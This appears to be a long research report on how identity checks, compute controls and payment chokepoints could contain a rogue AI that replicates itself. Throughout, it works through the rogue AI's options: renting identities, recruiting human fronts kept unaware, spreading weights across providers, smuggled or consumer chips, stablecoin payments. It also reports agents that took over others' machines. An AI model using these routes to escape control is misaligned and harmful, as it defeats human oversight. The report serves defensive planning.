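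Suppose a payment company flags any account that makes more than 1,000 payments a day. An AI can make 1,000 a day from every account indefinitely without being flagged. If the company instead picks a secret limit between 500 and 1,000 at random each day, an account that makes 550 payments a day has a 10% chance of exceeding the limit on any given day and a 96% chance of doing so at least once in 30 days. To be safe, the AI must stay at 500, so the secret limit halves the number of payments it can make from each account.

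A rogue AI could make up for lower, secret limits by opening twice as many accounts, or sacrifice a few accounts to learn how the limits work. The lower limits would also flag more innocent customers, who would struggle to follow or appeal a rule they can't see. And secrecy fails if the AI works inside the company that sets the limits, or has broken into it.

### Identifying legitimate agents instead

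Companies could also ask legitimate agents to prove who they are and then focus their scrutiny on those that don't. Alan Chan and colleagues developed much of this idea. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), an identifier accompanies an agent's requests and links each action to the agent, its user, its developer and the company that runs it. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) assigns identifiers to instances, such as a single chat session, and argues that they are most justified when an AI makes financial transactions or contacts real people. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that an identifier could link sub-agents to the agent that created them, which would expose an agent that split a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces.

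Tomašev and colleagues propose a stricter version for agent markets that they would keep separate from the open internet. Before trading, an agent would need a registered cryptographic identity tied to its owner's verified legal identity. So would any agent it created.

A website also has to know that an identifier is genuine. Signed traffic lets it check this with a pair of cryptographic keys. The company that runs an agent publishes one key and keeps the other secret. The agent signs each request with the secret key, and the website checks the signature against the published one. Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard that Cloudflare supports, works this way.

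A valid signature proves who sent a request, but not why. Weiss and colleagues want bots to identify themselves verifiably and declare their purpose. More than a third of the crawler activity they see comes from bots that combine several purposes, so a site owner may know whose bot is visiting without knowing what it will do with the pages.

Payment companies are also developing credentials. Google's AP2 lets merchants verify that a user authorized an agent's purchase. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay, both from 2025, let merchants check that an agent is registered and is acting for a cardholder. According to Dune, a blockchain-data company, more than 20 European banks are piloting a Visa tool for agents' card payments. A card can be traced to a customer whom a bank has identified, but an x402 wallet may be traceable only to a cryptographic key.

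The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked in February 2026 how existing methods of identifying and authorizing software could apply to AI agents. NIST's standards are generally voluntary for private companies. *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that competing AI companies are also working on common protocols to let agents communicate with one another. Agents can do this without anyone disclosing who owns them.

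### How many agents would have to take part

These schemes ease the base-rate problem only if nearly all legitimate agents join. Suppose some share of the 20 million legitimate accounts authenticate, no rogue account does, and the detector from the earlier example examines only accounts that don't authenticate.

| Legitimate accounts that authenticate | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
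|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | 0.9% |
| 50% | 10,000 | 1.9% |
| 90% | 2,000 | 9% |
| 99% | 200 | 49% |
| 99.9% | 20 | 90% |

Getting half of all agents to authenticate achieves almost nothing, while raising the share from 99% to 99.9% helps as much as many years of work on the detector might. Reaching such levels would probably require a rule that services turn away unidentified agents.

Even that rule would leave a gap, because a rogue AI could pose as a person or an ordinary program. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* points out that ordinary programs have no identifiers and that giving every program one could be infeasible. A service that deals only with agents can require identification, but this is harder for a service that also deals with people and ordinary programs.

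Services could close the gap by making people prove their identity too, but this would considerably reduce privacy. An identifier that links an agent to its user lets anyone who sees it follow that person from one service to another, and could help attackers single out particular users. *Visibility into AI Agents* allows for identifiers that only certain parties can see. A registry might, for example, give a website a code that proves an agent has an owner, and reveal the owner's name only under a court order. But a registry that holds everyone's name is an attractive target. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the AI itself, might take over the central infrastructure, and an AI that controlled a registry could issue itself valid identities.

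### Stolen identities and human fronts

A rogue AI can also steal a legitimate agent's identity by taking its secret key. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face used stolen credentials. A key that is valid for only an hour, or that never leaves a secure chip, is less useful to a thief. But an AI that controls the machine where the legitimate agent runs may be able to send its requests through that agent without stealing the key.

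Renting an identity may be simpler. If someone with a verified account let an AI use it for $100 a month, the rent would add less than 5% to the cost of a highly active agent at $75 a day. Suppose rogue AIs got valid credentials for 100 of their 200 accounts this way, and 99% of legitimate accounts were authenticated. The detector would catch 95 of the other 100 rogue accounts and raise 200 false alerts. The 100 with credentials would get less scrutiny than they would without the authentication scheme.

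People might even knowingly front for an AI by registering its companies and signing its contracts, some for money and others because they liked the AI or believed in its aims. The arrangement can look exactly like an honest one. Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* describes a company that an AI operates in public with a $100 budget. A human set up the accounts that an AI legally cannot open, handed over a prepaid card and stepped back. The AI has instructions never to pretend that a human is behind the business. A rogue AI with a similar helper could operate without that rule, and every identity check would still find a real person with real documents.

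The April 2026 version of *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) notes that agents can already hire people for physical tasks through a platform called RentaHuman, and might recruit them for illegal ones. It suggests holding people liable if they materially enable or profit from a harmful agent. Liability could deter someone who would front for an AI for $100 a month, but perhaps not someone who believed in the AI.

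Fronts also create a risk for the AI, because they may tell others what they are doing. If one person can plausibly own ten accounts, an AI with 1,000 accounts needs 100 fronts. If each front has a 1% chance per month of confessing or boasting to somebody who reports it, the AI has a 37% chance of getting through the first month without a report, and about a 0.2% chance of getting through six months. It could reduce the danger by keeping the fronts ignorant of one another, so that each could expose only ten accounts.

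The AI could reduce it further by not telling its fronts what they were working for. A front who believes the business belongs to a shy foreign investor has no secret to reveal and will answer a bank's questions sincerely. To catch this arrangement, the bank would have to ask who gives the front instructions and check that this person exists.

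## Controlling the compute a rogue AI needs

A rogue AI can pass an identity check by using a front with genuine documents, but it must still obtain machines to run on. Compute is the leading candidate for a chokepoint because every AI needs it, few factories make advanced chips, and most of those chips are in large data centers. Defenders can act when chips are made, shipped, rented, or running, or through controls built into them.

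### Who owns the chips

The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do as many calculations per second. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google owns the most, with around a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022.

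The other 29% belongs to smaller cloud companies, some AI developers, Chinese firms and a sizable group of owners that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* identifies only as "Other". The true share outside the five giants is probably higher, because these estimates leave out smuggled chips.

The companies that own AI chips are also often not the ones using them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies, and Epoch AI thinks most of the world's AI compute goes to users other than the leading developers. So although the 71% figure means that only a few companies would have to cooperate in a system of controls, those companies may not know what their customers are running.

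### What one copy needs

A model can run at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the memory of the chips. The space they take up, in bytes, is

number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

where the parameters are the individual numbers that make up the weights. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a standard server with eight of them has 640. Developers seldom publish the size of their best models, so the sizes below are assumptions.

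| Parameters | Bits per parameter | Size of the weights | Eight-chip servers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 4 | 0.5 terabytes | 1 |
| 1 trillion | 8 | 1 terabyte | 2 |
| 10 trillion | 4 | 5 terabytes | 8 |
| 10 trillion | 8 | 10 terabytes | 16 |

The smaller model needs 8 to 16 chips, the minimum that Bollinger and colleagues give for a frontier model. The larger one needs some extra memory for the text it is processing, so 20 servers, or 160 chips, would be realistic at 8-bit precision.

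Those servers can be in different buildings. Each can hold a twentieth of the model and pass its intermediate results to the next. If the result for one token is 32 kilobytes, an ordinary data-center connection of one gigabyte per second can carry about 30,000 tokens a second. At half that rate, the AI would produce 1.3 billion tokens a day, enough to run about 260 highly active agents at once, at 5 million tokens a day each. Each agent would respond slowly, because every token has to pass through all 20 servers.

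At an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour, the 20 servers cost $11,520 a day, or about $44 per agent. The AI must rent enough servers to hold all its weights before it can run at all, so it can't start with one agent for $44 a day. If each agent earned $90 a day, as in the earlier example of a self-funded AI, 128 of them would need paid work just to cover the rent.

Renting each server from a different company would hide the full size of the operation but also make it fragile. If each of 20 servers has a 1% chance of being shut off on any given day, the chance that all of them keep running is 82% for one day and only 0.2% for 30 days. The AI would need spare servers ready to take over.

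160 chips is a very small share of the world's supply. Of every million H100-equivalents, about 290,000 belong to someone other than the five largest owners. Controls that covered 99.9% of those would still miss 290, enough to run one copy of the larger model. Compute controls are therefore much better suited to limiting how large a rogue AI grows than to preventing every copy from running.

### Five kinds of control

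In 2025, Barnett and colleagues rated the technical readiness of many possible controls. "High" means a control faces no technological hurdles, "medium" means it needs significant work, and "low" means it has no working prototype. They did not rate customer checks at cloud companies.

| Control | Technical readiness in 2025 | US legal status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking factories and shipments | High for tracking shipments, medium for inspecting factories | Export licenses in force for some chips and countries |
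| Verifying where chips are | Low for methods built into chips, high for inspections | In a bill that Congress has not yet passed |
| Checking who rents chips | Not rated | In force for overseas data centers, to restrict Chinese customers |
| Monitoring what chips run | High at the data center, low in chips or software | Not part of the new rule or the pending bills |
| Chips that need a renewable license | Low | Not required, and the pending bill disclaims any "kill switch" |

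The United States designed these measures mainly to keep advanced chips from China. They could also hinder a rogue AI, though sometimes only as a side effect.

### From the factory to the data center

Defenders have the fewest suppliers to watch at the chip manufacturing stage. Governments can also detect new chipmakers early, because advanced chip factories are expensive and hard to hide. Barnett and colleagues give a high rating to monitoring for the construction of new factories.

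US rules already require chip factories to presume that certain advanced chips are restricted unless they can show otherwise. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 gives them fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the designer lacks US approval, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The same rule requires a license to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. The rule also formally cancels a Biden-era plan for worldwide licensing, which the government never enforced.

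Records become less reliable once a chip reaches its first buyer. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, recommended requiring notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes a case in which more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* cites $2.5 billion in sales of smuggled chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026 that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

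The 8,000 chips sent to Russia could run 50 copies of the 10-trillion-parameter model, with about 13,000 active agents in total. At the same price per chip, a rogue AI could buy the 160 chips needed for one copy for $6 million. It could use the existing black market, although the smugglers might cheat or expose it.

### Verifying where chips are

Location verification is meant to reveal when a chip has been moved from where it should be. In the ping-based version, a server at a known location sends a signal to the chip, which replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. Light travels about 186 miles in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 186 miles away. Whoever holds the chip can delay the reply but can't make it travel faster than light. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains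 that GPS is less suitable because its signals don't get through data-center walls and are easy to fake.

Delays from network equipment make the location estimate less precise. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports an accuracy of about 20 miles at best, a distance light can travel and return in a fifth of a millisecond. That is accurate enough to tell Singapore from Shanghai, but not to tell apart two data centers in the same city. Somebody who extracted a chip's secret key could also put the key in a different device near the server and answer from there.

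CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 assessment from a research center at Georgetown University, favors a central ping-based system, with physical inspections to follow up on suspicious results. It concludes that the system's cost would be manageable but not trivial, and that the system would produce leads and raise smugglers' costs. But it finds significant shortcomings and argues that they have received too little attention. CSET wants a certified third party to run the servers, which would avoid conflicts of interest.

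Chip-based tracking has advanced since Barnett and colleagues gave it a low rating. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that on November 30 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialize in renting AI chips) outside the United States to use its tracking software. Voltgrid News reports that the tool covers 100,000 chips but that Nvidia has not said when the requirement will begin.

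The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require a way to check whether exported AI chips have been diverted. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the idea "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him the company could do it. They put nothing in writing, but Nvidia's new tool makes Foster's account easier to believe.

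The Chip Security Act leaves the choice of method open. The version that a House committee approved in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would let the Commerce Department accept periodic inspections instead of pings and give it up to a year to impose a requirement. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that owners who expect an inspection can move chips beforehand. As of December 4, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill, which Congress had not yet passed (*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, Faisal, 2026).

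Location checks help mainly by limiting the number of untracked chips, which leaves a rogue AI fewer places to run outside approved data centers. Even perfect checks would miss a rogue AI that rents or hacks chips inside an approved data center, because those chips are where they should be. To catch it there, defenders need to know who is using the chips.

### Checking who rents them

Know-your-customer rules require a provider to establish who a customer is before selling a service. Banks have had this duty for decades, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extends a version of it to compute. The rule requires overseas data centers, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including who owns or controls them. Advanced chips require a license if they will provide a "significant volume"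 of computing power to companies with headquarters or parents in China or other countries under US arms embargoes.

*Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) gives the limit as 12 million points of processing performance. An H100 scores about 15,800 points on the measure that US export rules use, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. Data centers that were already over the limit have until February 17, 2027 to get a license. One of the pending bills, the AI Overwatch Act, also targets Chinese companies' remote use of chips.

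A limit of 760 chips makes sense if the aim is to stop Chinese companies from training large models, but a rogue AI could run four copies of the 10-trillion-parameter model on fewer chips than that. The AI would also have no reason to use a Chinese company. A rule aimed at rogue AI would need a much lower limit and would have to apply everywhere. It would also have to require providers to share information about their customers, because an AI that rents one server from each of 20 companies looks like a small customer to each of them.

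Nvidia can see more of the market than any one cloud company. Faisal cites a report by The Information that before neoclouds receive chips, they must now tell Nvidia who their customers are and how much capacity each needs. If Nvidia combined these lists, it might notice the same customer at several providers, but it would still miss an AI that used a different front at each.

Customer checks also do nothing against an AI that breaks into servers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

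### Monitoring what the chips run

Data-center operators can learn something about a customer's work without reading the customer's data. Training a large model usually keeps many chips exchanging data, whereas a finished model answering requests sends much less between servers. Barnett and colleagues therefore list classifying work by outside measurements as one of the methods available at the data center. Others include switches that turn chips off and limits on the connections between chips.

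These measurements may expose a secret training run, but they are much less useful for finding a rogue copy, whose traffic and power use can match those of a legitimate AI doing the same work. A stricter system would let chips run only approved programs, which would block an unknown model even if nobody recognized it as rogue. But cloud customers start new programs all the time, and approving each one would be slow and intrusive. Barnett and colleagues also warn that monitoring software may be easier to subvert than other controls, which is a particular worry when the monitored program is good at hacking.

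Another proposal is to slow the connections between chips. The *Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook* suggests selling chips in fixed sets with limited bandwidth to anything outside the set, which would prevent buyers from combining sets to train large models. Training needs fast connections, but the 20 servers in the earlier example need only one gigabyte per second to run a finished model. A bandwidth limit that stopped a rogue AI from training a successor might therefore leave its existing copies running.

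### Chips that need a license to run

The most direct control would be to build permission into the chip. In 2024 CNAS proposed chips that work only with a valid "operating license", as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* recounts. One way to do this takes four steps:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip an identity and a secure component that can check digital signatures.
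2. A licensing authority signs a license for that chip, good for a fixed time or a fixed amount of computing.
3. The chip checks the signature and runs until the license is used up.
4. The owner applies for a new license, and the authority refuses if the chip is missing or somebody has misused it.

A licensed chip stops working unless somebody renews its permission, so licensing works even when defenders don't know where a stolen chip is. The other controls require somebody to find the chip and take action. With 30-day licenses, a chip stolen at a random moment would keep working for 15 days on average, which is a long time if an AI can double its servers every day. One-hour licenses would be much safer against theft, but if the licensing authority failed for an hour, hospitals and banks could be unable to use their chips.

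CNAS cautions that existing versions of the technology would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them, and that countries would have to agree to put it in all cutting-edge chips. Chips already sold would still lack it. Barnett and colleagues cite a forecast that AI compute would grow tenfold in two years. At that rate, if every new chip needed a license from today, unlicensed chips would make up about a tenth of the world's AI compute in two years. That is still far more than a rogue AI needs to run a few copies of itself, but one trying to compete with the largest developers would be at a growing disadvantage.

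US law is not moving toward licensed chips. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, quotes a clause from an earlier version of the bill in *The Chip Security Act*. Under that clause, the bill could not be read as requiring a mechanism that could hinder a chip's capability, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Nvidia opposes kill switches and back doors in its chips. Its objection has some merit, because an attacker who took over the licensing authority could turn off other people's chips or license its own.

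### Could defenders shut a rogue AI out?

Safety researchers disagree about how well compute controls would work against autonomous replication, in which AI agents keep themselves running and spread without human help. Some think AI agents may be hard to stop from committing crimes but relatively easy to stop from spending the proceeds on compute. An AI also becomes easier to detect as it puts more copies to work. And if governments could agree to drastically slow AI development, they could probably agree to stop rogue agents too.

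The opposing view is that many of the world's chips go untracked. An AI could pay people to buy gaming cards in shops, have deliveries sent to intermediaries, or set up fake start-ups to order data-center chips. It could also rent chips, since customers have been able to get several eight-chip H100 servers without an identity check. If the United States and its allies tightened their rules, other countries might keep looser ones to attract business.

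The AI also might not need a commercial data center. The 160 chips in the example draw about 112 kilowatts, and Epoch AI says a data center typically draws about twice as much power as its chips. The whole installation would use about as much power as 180 American homes, an amount a large office building could supply. An AI that split into dozens or hundreds of independent cells in different places might be as hard to eliminate as the insurgent networks in Iraq.

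Those who doubt that defenders could eliminate every copy of a rogue AI still agree that the world could keep rogue AIs out of most of the chip supply, and that the AIs' position would worsen as manufacturers handled newer chips more carefully. They don't expect rogue AIs to get even 5% of the world's chips or to rival a well-funded developer. The remaining disagreement is about how much harm a small population of rogue AIs could do. Shutting them out of most of the chip supply may be enough if takeover requires millions of copies, but not if it requires only one very capable copy and a few months.

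A ban on unregistered chips would be costly and unpopular, so governments might accept it only after a serious incident. By then, some copies of the AI might already have the compute they needed. Surviving rogue agents could also make it harder to maintain an agreed slowdown, because they would not be bound by it.

### Whether models can get compute on their own

The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench (2025) tests some of the skills an AI would need to replicate on its own. Its 86 tasks cover four areas: obtaining money and computing power, copying a model's weights, starting the copy on new machines, and keeping it running. The five frontier models tested could rent servers from cloud companies, write programs that spread themselves, and copy weights that had only simple protection. They struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would survive for long. The institute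 concluded that none posed a credible threat of replicating on its own, but that they were improving quickly.

The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 confirmed the improvement. The best models that year had a success rate of about 60% on its replication tests, up from 5% in 2023. The institute still thought a real attempt was unlikely to succeed, because the tests are simplified and a real provider may notice things that a simulated one would not.

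A model's success on separate tasks can also overstate its ability to complete the whole process. If replication takes four steps and a model manages each 60% of the time, it completes all four only 13% of the time. But a model that can try ten times without penalty will probably succeed at least once.

The models in those tests are now at least a year old. METR found in early 2026 that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments, and in July OpenAI's agents got hold of other people's machines without renting any. RepliBench's models had trouble with identity checks, which is a reason to add more such checks, even though an AI with stolen access or a person acting for it can avoid them.

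### What erodes the control

A fixed number of chips becomes more useful every year as developers find more efficient methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 operations a year from now and 2.8 × 10^24 in two years.

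Rules based on the size of a training run go out of date quickly. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations for most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. A rule that covered only runs above that size would have missed these models. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, though he describes compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

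More efficient training doesn't reduce the memory needed to run a given model, so the 160 chips in the example would not fall to 27 in a year. The number could still fall as developers learn to get the same ability from smaller models and as chips improve. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's 80. Three servers of eight B300s could hold the 10-trillion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter, compared with eight servers of H100s.

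Whether this defeats compute controls depends on the danger. Suppose controls hold a rogue AI to 1,000 chips while a legitimate developer has a million. If both use the same methods, a sixfold gain leaves the developer's advantage at a thousand to one. That may be enough in a contest over money, research or cyber defense, where the outcome depends on which side is stronger. The advantage doesn't help if the rogue AI's plan needs a fixed amount of skill, as designing a pathogen might, because 1,000 chips will eventually be enough. Compute controls only delay such plans, and that time has to be used to prepare route-specific defenses.

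Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that better algorithms, weak enforcement and a growing gray market have already undermined the assumption that chips are a permanent chokepoint. It predicts that people will get around "any single point of control". This is a fair warning about export controls, which must work even against a state that can build its own factories and chips. A rogue AI without a state's backing could not easily build either, but it could buy chips on the gray market.

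Consumer hardware is harder to control. A gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, so about 210 of them could hold the 10-trillion-parameter model at 4 bits, though they would run it less efficiently than data-center chips. Smaller models need only a few cards. Barnett and colleagues rate readiness to monitor or restrict consumer compute as low. They hope governments can exempt it, unless advanced models have already spread widely or dangerous work comes to need very little compute.

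Open-weight models, which anyone can download, make that exception more likely. A rogue AI short of chips could give routine work to a smaller open model and run its own weights only for harder tasks. An open model could also go rogue, and it would not have to steal its weights. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 on its own machines shows that such models can already do demanding security work. Barnett and colleagues see no technical obstacle to limiting the release of the most capable open models, but a limit would affect only future releases, since nobody can recall copies already downloaded.

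## Following the money

An AI that rents or buys its chips needs money. Governments have long tried to stop criminals by cutting off their money, and the same methods could hinder a rogue AI. Unlike most criminals, a rogue AI has no legal identity, so it cannot open a bank account or own a company in its own name. But it can create a cryptocurrency wallet, which requires only a pair of cryptographic keys.

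### From income to servers

A rogue AI would have to earn or steal money, hold it, move it and spend it. Different companies could see or stop it at each step.

| Step | Who could see it | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Earn money from customers | Freelance platforms, card networks and the bank that receives the payments | The same companies, by closing the account and keeping recent earnings |
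| Steal it | The victim | Whoever receives the money next |
| Hold it at a bank or exchange | The bank or exchange | The bank or exchange, sometimes under a court order |
| Hold stablecoins in its own wallet | Anyone who reads the blockchain | The issuer |
| Hold bitcoin or ether in its own wallet | Anyone who reads the blockchain | Nobody who lacks the key |
| Move it | The banks at both ends, or anyone who reads the blockchain | Banks, exchanges and some currency-swapping services |
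| Spend it | The cloud company or other merchant, and its payment company | The same companies, by refusing the sale |

A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to redeem for a fixed amount of ordinary money, usually one dollar. The issuer can block an address, which stops the tokens there from moving. Bitcoin and ether have no issuer, so defenders have to wait until the owner tries to exchange or spend them.

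North Korea already earns wages from companies that would never knowingly hire its citizens. *Justice Department Announces Coordinated Actions* (2026) describes remote computer workers who used stolen identities to get jobs, in schemes that affected more than 70 US companies. Helpers in the United States ran "laptop farms", where they kept the workers' computers switched on so that the workers seemed to be in the country. An AI could take remote jobs in the same way, but it might still need the helpers. They are the weak point because police can search the places where they keep the computers. In October 2026, investigators searched more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas and seized about 187 devices.

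### The banks behind the spam

The best evidence that payments can be a chokepoint comes from research on spam email. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues studied every service a spammer needs to make money. From August through October 2010, they collected nearly a billion web links from spam and visited the sites. They picked out those selling drugs, fake luxury goods or pirated software and grouped them by the sales organization behind each. Then they placed more than 100 orders by credit card and learned from the card issuer which bank had received each payment.

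They got this information for 76 purchases, and the payments had gone to only 13 banks. When the researchers weighted the sellers by how much spam advertised them, three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the goods.

Other services were concentrated too. A single Russian company had registered almost 40% of the domain names. But a spammer who lost a domain name could buy another for less than a dollar, and hacked computers that could host a site cost about $200 per thousand in Western countries and $5 to $10 per thousand in Asia. A new account for accepting cards took days or weeks to set up, and the researchers found no one who would provide one in under five days. Payment was therefore the best place to intervene, because spammers had few suppliers and could not switch quickly.

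Levchenko and colleagues did not buy from every site, so the 95% figure assumes that all the sites of one sales organization used the same bank. This was true of their purchases, with two exceptions. They kept placing orders for four months after the study, and although many sellers changed banks in that time, only one of the banks was new.

Levchenko and colleagues proposed that US banks refuse to pay banks on a blacklist, which investigators would update by making test purchases. They thought investigators could update the list faster than sellers could find new banks.

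### What happened when sellers lost their banks

Card networks and brand owners soon tried something similar. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) measured the results over two years. The researchers followed 40 sales organizations, 25 selling drugs and 15 selling pirated software. They attempted 676 orders, and the 429 that succeeded went through 30 banks.

From November 2011, brand owners made their own test purchases and complained to the card networks, which could fine the bank that had accepted the payment. In all but a few cases, the seller's account disappeared within 30 days. McCoy and colleagues recorded what happened when they next tried to buy from a seller whose account was no longer in use.

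| Result of later orders | Accounts with no complaint (185) | Accounts with a complaint (48) |
|---|---|---|
| Payment went to the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Payment went to a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further order succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints usually forced a seller to change banks but seldom put it out of business. They worked much better against pirated software, where the share of accounts with no further successful order rose from 18% to 38%, though the latter is only six of 16 accounts. For drugs, that share fell slightly. McCoy and colleagues attribute the difference to the persistence of one large software maker, which had pursued every seller and complained about each new account. Banks had little reason to accept a customer who was sure to bring complaints.

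The table also leaves out what it cost sellers to switch banks. Banks that serve risky merchants commonly hold back 10% of their revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds and fines. A seller that lost its account could lose all of this money, in many cases over $1 million, along with its sales while it looked for another bank.

The sellers adapted in several ways:

- **Screening customers.** Fourteen drug sellers telephoned buyers to check their orders, and some demanded a driver's license or a prescription. This made test purchases harder but drove away real customers. One advertiser paid on commission said that only about 10% of orders were going through.
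- **Dropping the complainant's products.** Only the owner of a brand could complain about it. Two software sellers stopped offering that company's programs, went on selling other companies' programs, and kept their banks.
- **Disguising the sale.** In 2010 nearly 90% of drug payments carried the correct code for the type of business. By mid-2012 close to 70% carried a false one, such as the code for cosmetics or groceries. One software seller used the account of a car rental agency in Spain.
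- **Taking other kinds of payment.** Some sellers tried Western Union, electronic checks, PayPal or Bitcoin. For pirated software, PayPal and Bitcoin did not work well enough to replace cards.

A rogue AI could use all of these, and the last would probably work better for it than for the spammers. They sold to ordinary shoppers, few of whom had bitcoin in 2012. An AI could sell to businesses and other AI agents that already pay in stablecoins.

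*Stress Testing the Booters* (2015) tested the same approach on "booters", websites that charge a fee to knock other sites offline by flooding them with traffic. Working with PayPal, the researchers reported the accounts that booters used to collect their fees. They monitored 60 booters for about six weeks in spring 2014 and analyzed the 23 most stable. They found that reporting accounts can limit a booter's ability to take payments and make taking them riskier. All 23 used PayPal again after the intervention, so the analysis leaves out any booters that lost it for good and may understate the effect. Six weeks is also too short to show whether the effect lasted.

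If investigators suspected that a rogue AI was running an online business, they could make a test purchase, such as hiring the business for a small job, and see where the payment went. They would still need some other reason to suspect that business, and the method would not work against an AI that gets its money only by theft.

Holdbacks could slow a self-funded AI even if nobody suspected it. In the earlier example, each copy saved $15 a day and could pay for another in ten days. If payment companies held back 10% of each copy's $90 daily revenue, it could save only $6 a day, and the next copy would take 25 days. A holdback of one-sixth would leave nothing to save until the first withheld money was released months later. The same rule would slow an honest start-up with thin profits just as much, which is why banks now reserve it for customers they consider risky.

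### The record of anti-money-laundering rules

The spam researchers knew which shops to investigate and followed each payment to a bank. Anti-money-laundering rules give banks the harder task of finding the criminals among all their customers. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets the international standards, issued its first 40 recommendations in 1990, and banks around the world now check their customers' identities and report suspicious payments.

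Pol (2020) concludes in *Anti-money laundering* that this policy has reduced criminal finances by less than 0.1%. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes the figures behind this estimate. Authorities intercept about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal money each year. Banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion a year to comply, or over $100 for every dollar intercepted, and pay another $8 billion in penalties.

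False alarms account for part of the cost. People in the industry commonly estimate that more than nine in ten alerts from banks' monitoring software are false, but outsiders can't easily check this because banks keep the records confidential. If the estimate is right, bank investigators spend most of their time on innocent customers, as they would with the hypothetical detector of rogue AI accounts.

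Pol's numbers are rough because nobody can count criminal income directly, and Pol acknowledges using "a broad brush". But even if the true share were ten times higher, authorities would still miss 99% of the money.

A better objection is that seizures are the wrong measure. If the rules deter people from crimes whose profits they could not launder, those crimes produce no money to seize. Pol argues that the real goal was to reduce serious crime and that governments never set a measurable target for this. That is a fair criticism of the governments, but it also means that seizure figures cannot show whether the rules deter crime.

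Other assessments are milder but still critical. Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, call the system complicated and expensive and find that it "seems far from effective", though they acknowledge that its effects are hard to measure. They propose eight principles for improving it. *The Global Anti-Financial Crime System is Broken*, a commentary from the Royal United Services Institute, a British security think tank, observes that financial crime persists even as banks report more of it.

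These results suggest that banks would rarely discover a rogue AI by themselves, but they could be more useful once somebody else had found one. A seized server might contain a wallet address or a cloud company's invoice, and investigators could follow the payments to other accounts and machines. This would probably add little cost, because banks already keep the records.

### The Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, hackers took more than $6 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, in the largest theft of its kind on record. The case is a good test of how far investigators can follow stolen money when they know where it started. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the FBI attributed the theft to a North Korean hacking group within days, published a list of the thieves' addresses and urged the industry to block payments from them.

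Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026) cites figures from Elliptic, a blockchain analysis company, on what had happened to the money about three weeks later. Elliptic valued the theft at $6.43 billion, slightly more than Binance's estimate.

| Where the money was on about November 20 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen or seized | $2.85 billion | 44% |
| Still in wallets linked to the theft | $2.35 billion | 37% |
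| The remainder | About $1.2 billion | 19% |

The remainder is only approximate, since currency prices changed during those weeks.

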